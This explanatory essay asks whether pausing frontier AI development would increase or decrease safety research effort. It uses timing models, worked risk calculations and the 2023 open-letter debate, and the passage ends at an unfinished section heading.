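# Would slowing AI bring more effort into safety research, or less?

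## What it means for safety effort to respond to a delay

AI safety research is work on making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. Some people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, want to slow the development of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) so that this research can catch up. But the extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection, as the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

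A delay is any slowing, pause or halt that makes a given level of AI capability arrive later. If frontier development stopped for two years, the world might get much more or much less than two extra years of safety work at today's level, because the halt could change how many people do the work and what resources they have. Economists call a quantity endogenous when it depends on the thing being studied. Here, an endogenous response is a change in safety effort caused by the delay or by the public attention around it.

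The response to a halt is the difference between the safety work done during it and the work that would have been done in the same calendar years anyway, rather than the difference from today's level. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, noted that the number of alignment researchers had already risen a good deal over several years and expected it to keep rising. If a field grows by 20 percent a year, for example, the next two years contain 1.2 + 1.44 = 2.64 times this year's work without any response to a halt. A rising head count during a pause therefore does not establish that there was a response.

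### People, money and computing power

Safety effort means the people, money and computing power devoted in a given year to making AI less likely to cause catastrophe. These can change at different speeds and in different directions. A foundation can double its grants within months, but nobody can double the supply of experienced interpretability researchers that fast. A laboratory could hire more safety staff while giving each of them less computing power.

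Computing power offers the simplest example of how two equally long pauses could have opposite effects on safety effort. Gan models a frontier laboratory that divides its compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed gives half its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. In one version of a pause on capability research, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all compute goes to customers and the safety share falls to zero. In another version, the freed half goes to safety research, and the safety share rises to 55 percent.

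Safety's share of compute can also be a misleading measure of effort, because total compute grows. In the scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that keeps safety's share at 5 percent doubles its safety compute in that time. Halting only the training of new models would not affect this growth, but a halt that also covered data centre construction would eventually end it.

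### New effort, moved effort and relabelled effort

Suppose several safety organisations together report a hundred more staff at the end of a pause than at the beginning. Forty are new effort, because they came from outside the field. They include physicists, software engineers and people who used to make models more capable. Another thirty are moved effort, because they already worked on safety for a different employer. The field gained nobody when they moved, although they may be more or less useful where they are now. The last thirty are relabelled effort, because they do the same work as before but their employer now calls them the safety team instead of the reliability team.

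The same sorting applies to money and compute. If a foundation has a fixed budget for the decade, a grant it pays this year is effort moved from a later year. For compute, Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under each rule for pacing a laboratory. If a rule sends freed compute to safety research, the regulator would have to confirm, among other things, that the compute is actually used for it.

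Some work can't be classified as purely safety or purely capabilities research. The essay *a note about differential technological development*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, describes an argument its author occasionally runs into, that a piece of research advances capabilities but advances alignment more, and so does good on balance. The author thinks that in most such cases the work does more harm than good. Whoever is right, anyone counting safety effort has to decide whether to include the people who do such work, and anyone halting capabilities research has to decide whether to stop them.

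### Ten researchers for two years, or twenty for one

More safety effort matters only to the extent that it lowers the risk of catastrophe at deployment. The rate of safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes. If the risk is 20 percent and the rate is 10 percent a year, the risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two.

Such a rate could be a calendar-time rate, which is the same every year no matter who is working, or an effort-based rate, which rises and falls with safety effort. Suppose ten researchers achieve the 10 percent a year just described, so that in two years they bring the risk down to 16.2 percent. Twenty researchers working for one year put in the same twenty researcher-years. With a calendar-time rate, they reach only 18 percent, because the extra ten people make no difference. If the rate is proportional to head count,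 they reach 16.2 percent, the same as the smaller group. If doubling the staff makes the group only one and a half times as productive, they reach about 17.1 percent.

McAleese, for example, measured safety progress in calendar time. He put the risk from a superintelligent AI built in 2022 at 50 percent and guessed that each year of alignment research would reduce it by about one percentage point, bringing it to zero in roughly fifty years. This is a fixed number of points a year rather than a fixed proportion, but it likewise depends only on the date. He acknowledged that the number of researchers, diminishing returns and the changing difficulty of the work would affect the rate, but guessed that they combine into something roughly linear.

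Gan models safety effort explicitly. Safety knowledge S grows at the rate σ(F) × y(s), where F is the capability of the frontier model and s is the share of compute in safety research. σ(F) is the monthly yield of research at the usual safety share, and y(s) scales that yield as the share changes. Each time S rises by ln 2 (about 0.69), the danger from a model of given capability, at a given pace of development, halves. In Gan's scenario y(s) is concave, so raising the safety share elevenfold, from 5 to 55 percent, speeds up learning less than elevenfold.

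Diminishing returns are one reason twenty people may get less done in a year than ten do in two. Another is that some research has to happen in sequence. The LessWrong essay has a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 are in five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are hired. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, losing two years means alignment isn't finished in time in this model, even if all 900 parallel person-years get done in exchange. One reader objected that the essay's examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as wartime shows. Another participant replied that alignment is still far from being a well-specified engineering problem. The value of a delay depends partly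 on who is right, because a delay gives sequential work more time, which hiring can't do.

A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, is more cautious about sequence. It calls this the factor its author is least sure of, and notes that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. People who start early can also recruit and train others, and an hour spent on this early could yield a hundred hours later. But specific research done early may turn out to address the wrong problem, and could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done closer to the danger. The ten researchers therefore have a second year to recruit and correct course, while the twenty start with more people, before anyone knows which problems matter most.

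### Attention and delay are different causes

The effect of a delay on safety effort is distinct from the effect of public salience, which is how prominent AI risk is to the public, press, funders and officials. The two are easy to confuse because demands for a pause usually come with public alarm about AI. Salience can change safety effort even if development continues as before. For example, a student might read about the risk and choose a different career, or a minister might set up an office. A delay affects other things, such as how long researchers have before the next model and how laboratories use their staff and chips in the meantime.

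*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), describes two possible results if calls for a pause fail. The calls might still bring more funding for safety work, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing. Or, if no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning might lose credibility. Either result would be an effect of attention rather than delay, since nobody would have slowed down.

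Delay can also happen without much attention, which makes four possible combinations of the two. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes a developer "burning a lead" by slowing down alone, once it is far enough ahead of its rivals, and spending the time on safety. It could do this without telling the public. A chip shortage would also slow development, for reasons unrelated to safety.

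| | Development fast | Development slowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention low** | Broadly, the 2010s | A leading laboratory slows down quietly, or chips run short |
| **Attention high** | 2023 | A government orders a pause after a public campaign |

To find the effect of a delay, we have to compare situations in the same row, where attention is equal and speed differs. The events of 2023 do not allow that comparison. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply that year, and an open letter asked for a six-month pause, but development continued. This was a change down the left-hand column, so any later growth in the safety field cannot by itself show what a pause would do.

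Actual pauses are likely to be messier than the table. A laboratory that announces a halt makes news, which raises attention, and public pressure may have caused the halt in the first place. When delay and attention change together, their joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

### The cost of waiting, and how a pause ends

The amount of safety work a delay produces matters mainly because waiting does harm; otherwise, even slow work would be enough given time. People go on dying while they wait for whatever benefits advanced AI would bring, and wars and pandemics remain possible. Background hazard is the yearly chance of disaster or death from causes other than AI during the wait. Bostrom compares this to a patient with severe heart disease who puts off a risky operation in the hope of a better surgeon, and may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and he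 thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent most of those deaths.

The hazard of waiting depends on whose survival is at stake. Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of death for an individual at about 0.75 percent (some 60 million deaths among 8 billion people), and the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation's future at about 0.1 percent. Assuming that safe superintelligence would remove both hazards, he estimates that further delay is worthwhile if each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. McAleese's guess of one point a year is at the top of that range, but it depends on each added year containing a year's worth of research. Models of the best time to deploy a risky technology compare the hazard of waiting with the rate of safety progress.

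AI can still do harm during a pause. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which stops while the pause lasts, from the danger of using current models, which continues every month.

How a pause ends also matters. A fixed-length pause ends on a set date, whatever researchers have learned by then, while a conditional pause ends only when developers meet a stated safety requirement. Bostrom argues that once tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, then unlike any fixed delay, a policy that responds to the results allows an early launch when the tests go well and a later one when they go badly. This works only if the people in charge base the launch decision on the results. Carlsmith likewise prefers restraint at each stage of development, lifted when developers meet that stage's standard, over one big pause after which the race resumes. He warns against requiring a formal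 proof of safety, since the background hazard accumulates until someone can supply one.

More safety effort lowers the risk at the end of a fixed-length pause, but it shortens a conditional pause, whose length therefore depends on how safety effort responds to it. Gan's scenario gives a sense of scale, though its figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. The scenario's most advanced model is about 57 times as dangerous as the permitted limit, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. That takes at least 17.2 months if the laboratory devotes all its compute to safety research. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months. Gan's deadline, which represents the time before a rival catches up, is 30 months for all of development.

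## How the response changes the best length of a delay

Bostrom summarises several models for weighing safety progress against the hazard of waiting. The simplest gives an exact rule for when to stop waiting, but it takes the rate of safety progress as given. If that rate depends on safety effort, the best delay can get longer or shorter, and its length is a poor guide to how good the outcome is.

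### When to stop waiting

Suppose humanity could deploy a superintelligent AI at any time. With probability P, deployment causes a catastrophe. Otherwise it succeeds and removes all other dangers too. Until then, humanity faces a background hazard of m a year. The only goal is to maximise the chance of a good outcome. The chance of surviving a wait of t years is e^(−mt), so the chance of a good outcome is

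W = e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

Waiting a little longer changes W in two ways. If r is the rate of safety progress, research lowers P by rP a year. Meanwhile the background hazard destroys m(1 − P) a year, because a disaster during the wait costs something only if deployment would have gone well. Waiting therefore pays as long as rP is greater than m(1 − P), and the best time to deploy comes when

rP / (1 − P) = m.

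With a constant r, this means deploying when P has fallen to m/(m + r). This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, though a technology that starts out more dangerous takes longer to reach it.

Suppose P starts at 20 percent, r is 10 percent a year and m is 0.5 percent a year. Nobody has measured any of these. The rates are continuous, so a year of research at 10 percent multiplies the risk by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The threshold is 0.005/0.105, or 4.8 percent. The risk has to fall by a factor of 4.2 to reach it, which takes ln(4.2)/0.1, or about 14.4 years. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 percent under immediate deployment to 88.6 percent.

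Now let r respond to effort. The table applies the same rule to five cases, all starting from a risk of 20 percent.

| Rate of safety progress | Best wait | Risk at deployment | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% a year | 14.4 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| Starts at 10%, grows 10% a year | 13.1 years | 1.3% | 92.4% |
| Starts at 10%, shrinks 10% a year | 9.1 years | 11% | 85.0% |
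| Doubles at once to 20% and stays there | 10.5 years | 2.4% | 92.6% |
| Halves at once to 5% and stays there | 15.8 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |

The best delay is shorter if r, the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year, grows or shrinks by 10 percent a year than if it stays constant. Waiting stops being worthwhile when r times the remaining risk, P, gets too small, either because little risk is left or because research has slowed. In the growing case, researchers remove 37 percent of the remaining risk a year after 13.1 years, but that risk is only 1.3 percent. In the shrinking case, the remaining risk is 11 percent after 9.1 years, but researchers remove only 4 percent of it a year. In both cases, another year of research would lower the risk by about half a percentage point, which the background hazard during that year would cancel out.

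Some responses lengthen the best wait. If the rate halves at once and then holds steady, the best wait gets longer, because slow progress that continues is still worth waiting for. Slow enough growth also lengthens it a little, to 14.8 years at 3 percent a year. Diminishing returns can keep growth slow. Suppose that staff numbers grow by 10 percent a year, but doubling the staff makes the field only one and a half times as productive. Then r grows by just under 6 percent a year. The best wait is 14.3 years, almost the same as with no growth, but the risk at deployment is 2.1 percent instead of 4.8 percent.

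Getting the length of a pause slightly wrong has little effect on the chance of a good outcome. Suppose a government expects constant progress and sets the pause at 14.4 years, but r grows or shrinks by 10 percent a year. The chance of a good outcome is then less than one percentage point lower than it would be with the best length for that case. But it is more than seven percentage points higher when r grows than when it shrinks. For a government that can influence the response, doing so matters far more than finding the exact best length.

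The rule can also fail if the response takes time to arrive, because it compares only the immediate gain and loss from waiting. Suppose r is 1 percent a year for the first three years, while a new field hires and trains people, and 10 percent after that. At the start, waiting gains 0.2 percentage points a year and loses 0.4, so under the rule, a government should deploy immediately. But waiting 17 years would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 87.5 percent.

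### How fast, and at what cost

The results so far depend on r and m, and estimates of both vary enormously. McAleese guessed that each year of delay would lower the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point, from a starting risk of 50 percent. On that guess, development should speed up if each year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 percent of risk from other sources, and slow down if it adds less. The comparison is close because of human-made dangers. If the only other dangers were natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, a year's delay would add about 0.0001 percent, and the case for waiting would be overwhelming.

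The exact rule favors waiting somewhat more than his comparison does. At a deployment risk of 50 percent, half of the futures that a background disaster would destroy would have ended badly anyway, so the break-even hazard is 2 percent rather than 1 percent.

The assumption that progress follows a straight line affects both the best wait and the risk left at the end of it. With the example's 0.5 percent hazard, a fixed gain of one percentage point a year always outweighs the harm of waiting, so the best wait lasts the full fifty years, until no risk is left. Suppose instead that researchers remove 2 percent of the remaining risk each year. That is also one percentage point in the first year, so the two patterns would be hard to tell apart early on. But the best wait is now 46 years, and it ends with a 20 percent risk. An estimate within an order of magnitude isn't good enough for choosing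 a date, because at a tenth of McAleese's rate, with the same hazard, waiting would not be worthwhile at all. McAleese thought that level of accuracy was enough because existential risks differ from one another by several orders of magnitude.

The hazard varies even more, because it depends on whose interests count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that the average living person has 40 more years without superintelligence, which amounts to a 2.5 percent chance of death a year. He also assumes that success would bring medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching at once is better than never launching as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97 percent.

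With his 2.5 percent, the threshold in the worked example is 2.5/12.5, or 20 percent, so the best wait falls from 14.4 years to zero. With the 0.1 percent a year that Carlsmith gives for the loss of civilisation's future, the best wait would be about 30 years. The assumptions about AI and safety research are the same in all these cases.

Bostrom's first timing model is close to the simple rule, except that it maximises expected years of life. The table gives some of his results for two levels of initial risk.

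| Share of risk removed each year | Best delay, initial risk 20% | Best delay, initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, for the reasons given in the worked example. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and a pause itself changes the rate of progress, which would otherwise be 10 percent a year. If the rate fell to 1 percent, the best delay would drop from 9.4 years to zero, and people would accept the full 50 percent risk. If it rose to 50 percent, the best delay would be 3.9 years, and the risk at launch would be about 3 percent instead of about 19. At an initial risk of 20 percent, however, the same increase would lengthen the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years, because progress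 at the original rate was too slow to justify a longer wait.

The best delay when progress is slow depends on how much people value distant years of life. With progress of 1 percent a year and an initial risk of 50 percent, Bostrom finds that discounting future life-years at 3 percent a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. People who care less about living for centuries have less reason to take a risk for it. Discounting barely changes the results for fast progress, since those delays are short anyway.

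### Progress that jumps when the system exists

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a single rate for the whole wait, and Bostrom drops that assumption in a later model. He divides time into the years before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and a pause between building such a system and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can work only on theory and on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. He expects rapid progress at that point, slowing as researchers solve the easier problems.

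In one of Bostrom's scenarios, researchers remove 5 percent of the risk a year for the five years before AGI. After it arrives, the rate is 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause after AGI lasts about nine months if the initial risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent. When the decision-maker can also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best choice at an initial risk of 50 percent is to skip the five slow years and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

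The timing of a delay matters a lot in the model, because in this scenario the first 1.3 years after AGI cut the risk roughly in half, while the next five remove less than a quarter of what is left. But Bostrom assumes a rate of risk reduction for each phase rather than deriving it from the amount of effort. He attributes the jump in the rate after AGI to what researchers can study and which tools they can use. The model doesn't include people joining or leaving the field because of the pause, even though his list of a pause's possible side effects includes changes in funding for safety work.

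A model that included effort would also have to account for when that effort arrives. If a pause began only when AGI arrived, and new recruits needed a year or more of training, most of them would start useful work just as the productive period ended. Public attention in the preceding years could have brought them in earlier. The laboratory could move its existing computing power and experienced engineers to safety research within weeks, which makes moved effort more valuable here than it might look in a count of the whole field.

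The kind of effort also matters, because testing a system affects the best delay differently from making it safer. Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to the model and lets the launch date depend on their results. In one scenario, the tests double the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because good results justify launching sooner. People are better off on average in both cases. A pause that drew in mostly evaluators could therefore end sooner even if the field hadn't made AI any safer.

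### Where a pausing laboratory sends its compute

Gan comes closest to making the rate depend on effort, since safety research in his model progresses faster with more compute. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending with humans irreversibly losing control.

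In the model, half of ordinary safety learning comes from watching the AI systems a laboratory has deployed, which takes no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Learning therefore runs at about 2.2 times its usual speed in the pause that gives the freed compute to safety research, and at half its usual speed in the pause that gives all compute to customers.

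Each pause lasts 12 months and starts at the best time for that kind of pause. The chance of catastrophe falls by about 55 percentage points, to 20 percent, if the freed compute goes to safety research, and by about 12 points, to 63 percent, if it all goes to customers. Some of the 12-point reduction may not come from research, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by nearly 5 points even if safety research achieved nothing, although this assumes that moving faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous.

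He also examines a more drastic policy. The laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Customers receive nothing for 30 months. If safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes, this policy leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed. At the assumed productivity, the risk is 2 percent.

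These percentages rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The project estimated the 75 percent and guessed that outside risk assessments and a government cap on risk would reduce it to 40. Gan treats that regime as if it were a year-long pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same improvement. By this calculation, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, or about 64 percent in a year. With all compute in safety research, each of the 5.8 halvings that the scenario requires takes 2.9 months. McAleese's guess amounts to a reduction of about 2 percent in the first year. At a quarter of Gan's assumed productivity, the order of the options stays the same but the benefit shrinks: the pause with safety research lowers the risk by 21 points instead of 55, and the pause for customers lowers it by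 6.

Weak safety research is a bigger problem for a rule that makes developers wait for results than for a pause of fixed length. Gan models a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe, which slows the laboratory until its safety knowledge catches up, much as a conditional pause would. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the cap puts development 52 months behind schedule and raises the total risk by 20 percentage points, because the laboratory spends so long operating models that are already dangerous. At the same productivity, a 12-month pause that moves the freed compute into safety research still lowers the risk by about 20 points. This comparison depends on Gan's choice to adjust the danger of the models so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk, however poor the research. If he leaves the danger unchanged and halves the productivity, the risk at full speed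 rises to 93.5 percent, and the cap lowers it by 5 points.

In Gan's scenario, a year's pause works best at the very start if safety knowledge carries over fully to stronger models, even if research becomes three times as productive along the way. A late pause works better only if half of the earlier knowledge also becomes obsolete. Waiting until month nine then lowers the risk by 48 points rather than 45. But Bostrom assumes a far larger jump in productivity, from 5 to 70 percent a year once the real system exists. The disagreement depends on how much safety research improves when researchers can study the dangerous system itself, and neither model contains evidence on that.

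The model also doesn't explain how much effort will go into safety. It assumes that the laboratory follows a rule setting safety's share of compute at either 55 percent or zero. It leaves out the possibility that public alarm would raise the share or commercial pressure would lower it. The results show how much it matters whether a paused laboratory behaves more like the one that gives compute to its safety researchers or the one that uses it to serve customers, but they give no reason to expect either.

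### How long two rivals can keep a pause going

A finding that the best delay is many years long is of little use if the parties can't keep their agreement that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Either could cheat by secretly resuming development. Monitoring deters cheating if it would detect it early enough for the other country to respond, and both countries will pay for monitoring up to the value they get from cooperating.

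That time shrinks as the pause goes on, because compute keeps growing and a secret project that started later could advance faster. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader at the start of the pause, but less than six by month 24. As the warning gets shorter, the countries need more monitoring, until it costs more than cooperation is worth to them. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months.

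Safety research can postpone that date. If both countries do matching amounts of it and can verify each other's, cooperation lasts 25.5 months, because each gains more from the pause and has less reason to break it. Research that each side hides from the other would not have this effect. Halving the cost of monitoring would do more than safety research, extending cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than the number of months.

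In a pause of a year or two, a gradual response hardly matters. In the worked example, two years at a constant rate lower the risk from 20 to 16.4 percent. The risk falls to 16.0 percent if the rate grows by 10 percent a year, and to 16.7 percent if it shrinks by 10 percent a year. Doubling the rate on the first day would lower it to 13.4 percent. Moving existing people and chips into safety research could therefore help much more than a slow rise in the number of graduate students.

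### Effort that responds to attention or delay

Safety effort does not respond to public attention or to the delay itself in any of these models. Neither Bostrom's summary of earlier timing models nor Gan's review of related work describes a model in which it does.

The closest models in Bostrom's summary are models of economic growth. The economist Charles Jones argued in 2016 that safety behaves like a luxury good. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and extra years of life matter more, so they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020. In his model, humanity can already build technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth can improve its long-run chances by shortening this period. Safety effort responds to wealth in these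 models, so if a pause on AI slowed economic growth, it would reduce later spending on safety. But this effect works over decades and is little help in predicting what a laboratory would do in the first months of a halt. In 2024, Houlden extended Jones's later work on AI to include safety progress from pausing and from investment. That is closer, but Bostrom's one-line description doesn't mention any change in effort caused by the pause or by public concern.

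The simple rule can roughly separate the effect of attention from the effect of delay. Suppose a scare brings a burst of funding and recruits to safety research, and the burst adds two years' worth of ordinary research before it fades. In the worked example, this shortens the best wait by two years, from 14.4 to 12.4. The risk at deployment is still 4.8 percent, because the threshold depends on the rate of progress when the wait ends, and by then the rate has returned to 10 percent. The extra effort would lower the threshold only if it lasted until then.

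But the burst of research would also help without a delay. Suppose developers kept their planned deployment date, when the risk would otherwise have been 20 percent. Two extra years' worth of research before then would lower the risk to 16.4 percent. A two-year delay at the usual level of effort would lower it by the same amount, but would add two more years of background hazard.

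## The six-month pause proposed in 2023 and the argument over its effect on research

None of these models predicts how researchers, funders and laboratories would react to a delay. People argued about that in 2023, when they had a specific pause to consider. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused. A year later, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

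### What the six months were for

The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would oversee the protocols. Developers would shift from building larger models to making existing ones more reliable, interpretable and aligned. Meanwhile, governments would set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and pay for technical safety research.

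Much of the work proposed for the pause was institution-building. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote that the pause would allow time for new governance institutions, hardware monitoring, auditing, safety standards and protection against economic and democratic harm. He listed technical research further down, as something for governments to fund.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, acknowledged that the work the letter called for would take longer than six months. The institute mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate, and it thought the pause could direct political will towards the rest of the work. But laboratories could resume after six months whether or not anyone had finished the protocols. The proposal was therefore closer to a fixed-length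 pause than a conditional one, even though the institute also wrote that nobody should develop powerful AI until they were confident that its risks were manageable.

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute noted that by September the US Congress had held hearings and the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law. One signatory, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, said there that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' growing fears known. Another, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws. The institute credits its letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the letter, so it is hard to say how much of the attention the letter caused.

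Nobody paused, but the proposal is still a good test of the arguments, because some arguments that sound plausible for pauses in general don't apply to a six-month halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

The six-month pause might not have delayed anything. In September 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate about pausing AI among people who mostly thought AI was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought* that the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. He writes that most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model anyway. If they were right, any change in safety effort would have come from the publicity rather than the pause.

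### Would more people work on safety?

A delay can help even if nobody responds to it, because the safety field may keep growing before the more capable system arrives. Suppose the field grows by 20 percent a year, with or without a pause. After six months, about 10 percent more people would be available to study GPT-4's successor when it appears. After five years, the field would be two and a half times as large.

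Six months is too short for much of what could enlarge the field further. A new regulator would barely have hired its staff by the time the pause ended, and a student who started a doctorate after reading the letter would have finished it years later. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI development at the time, told Alexander that most people campaigning for a pause wanted one long enough for alignment research to succeed or for governments to put effective rules in place.

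However, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause could last much longer than its supporters intended. He pointed to temporary moratoria that had become permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Each extra year would also likely help safety research less, once people had solved the easier problems, while keeping every country from resuming would get harder.

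A short pause could add effort to safety research mainly by reassigning people who already work at the laboratories. An engineer who would have helped to train the next model could start work on interpretability the following week. The institute asked for something like this when it called for developers to refocus on making existing systems safer, but it set no target for staff or computing power. It also said that the pause did not cover other AI research or the use of existing products. A laboratory could therefore have complied in full while its engineers improved GPT-4 for customers and prepared the next training run. In terms of Gan's model, nothing in the letter would have led a laboratory to use the compute freed by the pause for safety research rather than for serving customers.

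The institute offered a reason why laboratories might choose safety. It believed that they would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, which a shared commitment would relieve. Akhil claimed that companies were cutting ethics and safety staff even as they tried to build AI with general human abilities. If competition was keeping safety budgets small, a pause that covered everyone could have raised them. But a known end date would have brought much of the pressure back, because a laboratory that assigned its engineers to safety research for six months would have fallen behind one that used the time to prepare for the end of the pause.

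A pause could also shrink the field. Many safety researchers work for companies that raise money on the promise of stronger models. If a long halt ended that promise, investors could leave and the companies could cut safety jobs along with others. This is much less of a worry with a six-month pause, because companies could keep selling their existing models. Public funding for safety research, which the institute also asked for, would protect against these cuts, but governments would have to provide the money before the jobs disappeared.

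Complacency is another worry that grows with the length of the pause. Some people choose safety research because they think the danger is close. If a government appeared to have dealt with it, both they and donors might choose something else. A six-month pause with a published end date would hardly have given that impression. An indefinite ban on frontier development could, and young researchers might reasonably see little reason to spend a career studying systems that nobody is allowed to build.

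A campaign for a pause can affect safety effort even if it fails. Companies might push safety researchers aside if managers came to see them as allies of people trying to shut the business down. Bostrom suggested that calls for a pause could instead bring in safety funding, as a more acceptable alternative. Events after 2023 can provide evidence about both predictions because they concern attention, not jobs during a halt. A year after the letter, Aguirre praised the US executive order on AI and Britain's international AI summit, but he was still calling for public funding of technical safety research.

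Some warnings about a loss of talent are about people who build more capable AI. In the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps by working remotely. That would not take anyone away from safety research, but it could make a pause less useful, because rivals would advance faster and the pausing countries would have less time before they had to resume.

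The same disagreement came up three years later in the comments on the LessWrong post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026). One participant argued that many talented people stay out of frontier AI because the leading laboratories seem impossible to catch, and that "armies" of them would join rival projects if a pause gave them a chance. Another replied that frontier AI is only a tiny part of what such people can do, and that they have plenty of opportunities to succeed by finding uses for existing AI. The reply added that companies already pursue the more efficient designs rivals might look for whenever they expect a return. Neither side offered evidence about how many people would join rival projects.

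### When finishing the work ends the pause

A conditional pause gives companies a reason to pay for safety research that a fixed-length pause does not. Suppose a laboratory expects its next model to earn $200 million a month and could hire a hundred more safety researchers for $100 million a year. If the pause ends on a set date, hiring them earns the laboratory nothing extra during the pause. If it ends when the laboratory meets a safety requirement, and the new researchers bring that forward by one month, the laboratory can expect to earn an extra $200 million, twice their annual cost.

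This incentive is strongest when the requirement holds back one laboratory at a time. A company that has to wait while its rivals launch new models loses customers to them, so it has a lot to gain from finishing quickly. That loss doesn't occur if every company has to wait. Shared requirements of the kind the institute had in mind would weaken the incentive further, because each company would do better if another paid for the research. Once one company had worked out how to make a system that met the protocols and published its methods, the others could use them too.

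A company also has an incentive only to meet the requirement, which may be easier than making its system safe. It could train its models to do well on the tests that assessors use, or spend money lobbying for easier ones. And a requirement that looks out of reach may not encourage any research. In March 2023, few people could have expected to show within six months that a system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If that had been the condition for resuming, a company might have found it cheaper to get the rule repealed than to meet it.

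Belrose expected politics to decide when a pause ended. She predicted that the question would become a culture war with almost no connection to the state of safety research, and that progress in other countries would create pressure to lift the pause early. If so, companies would have little reason to expect better safety results to end the pause sooner, and that incentive to do safety research would mostly disappear.

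In 2025, the signatories of a second Future of Life Institute statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Research could help to meet the scientific condition but could not guarantee public support, so the ban might stay in place even after a complete technical success.

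### Research with nothing stronger than GPT-4

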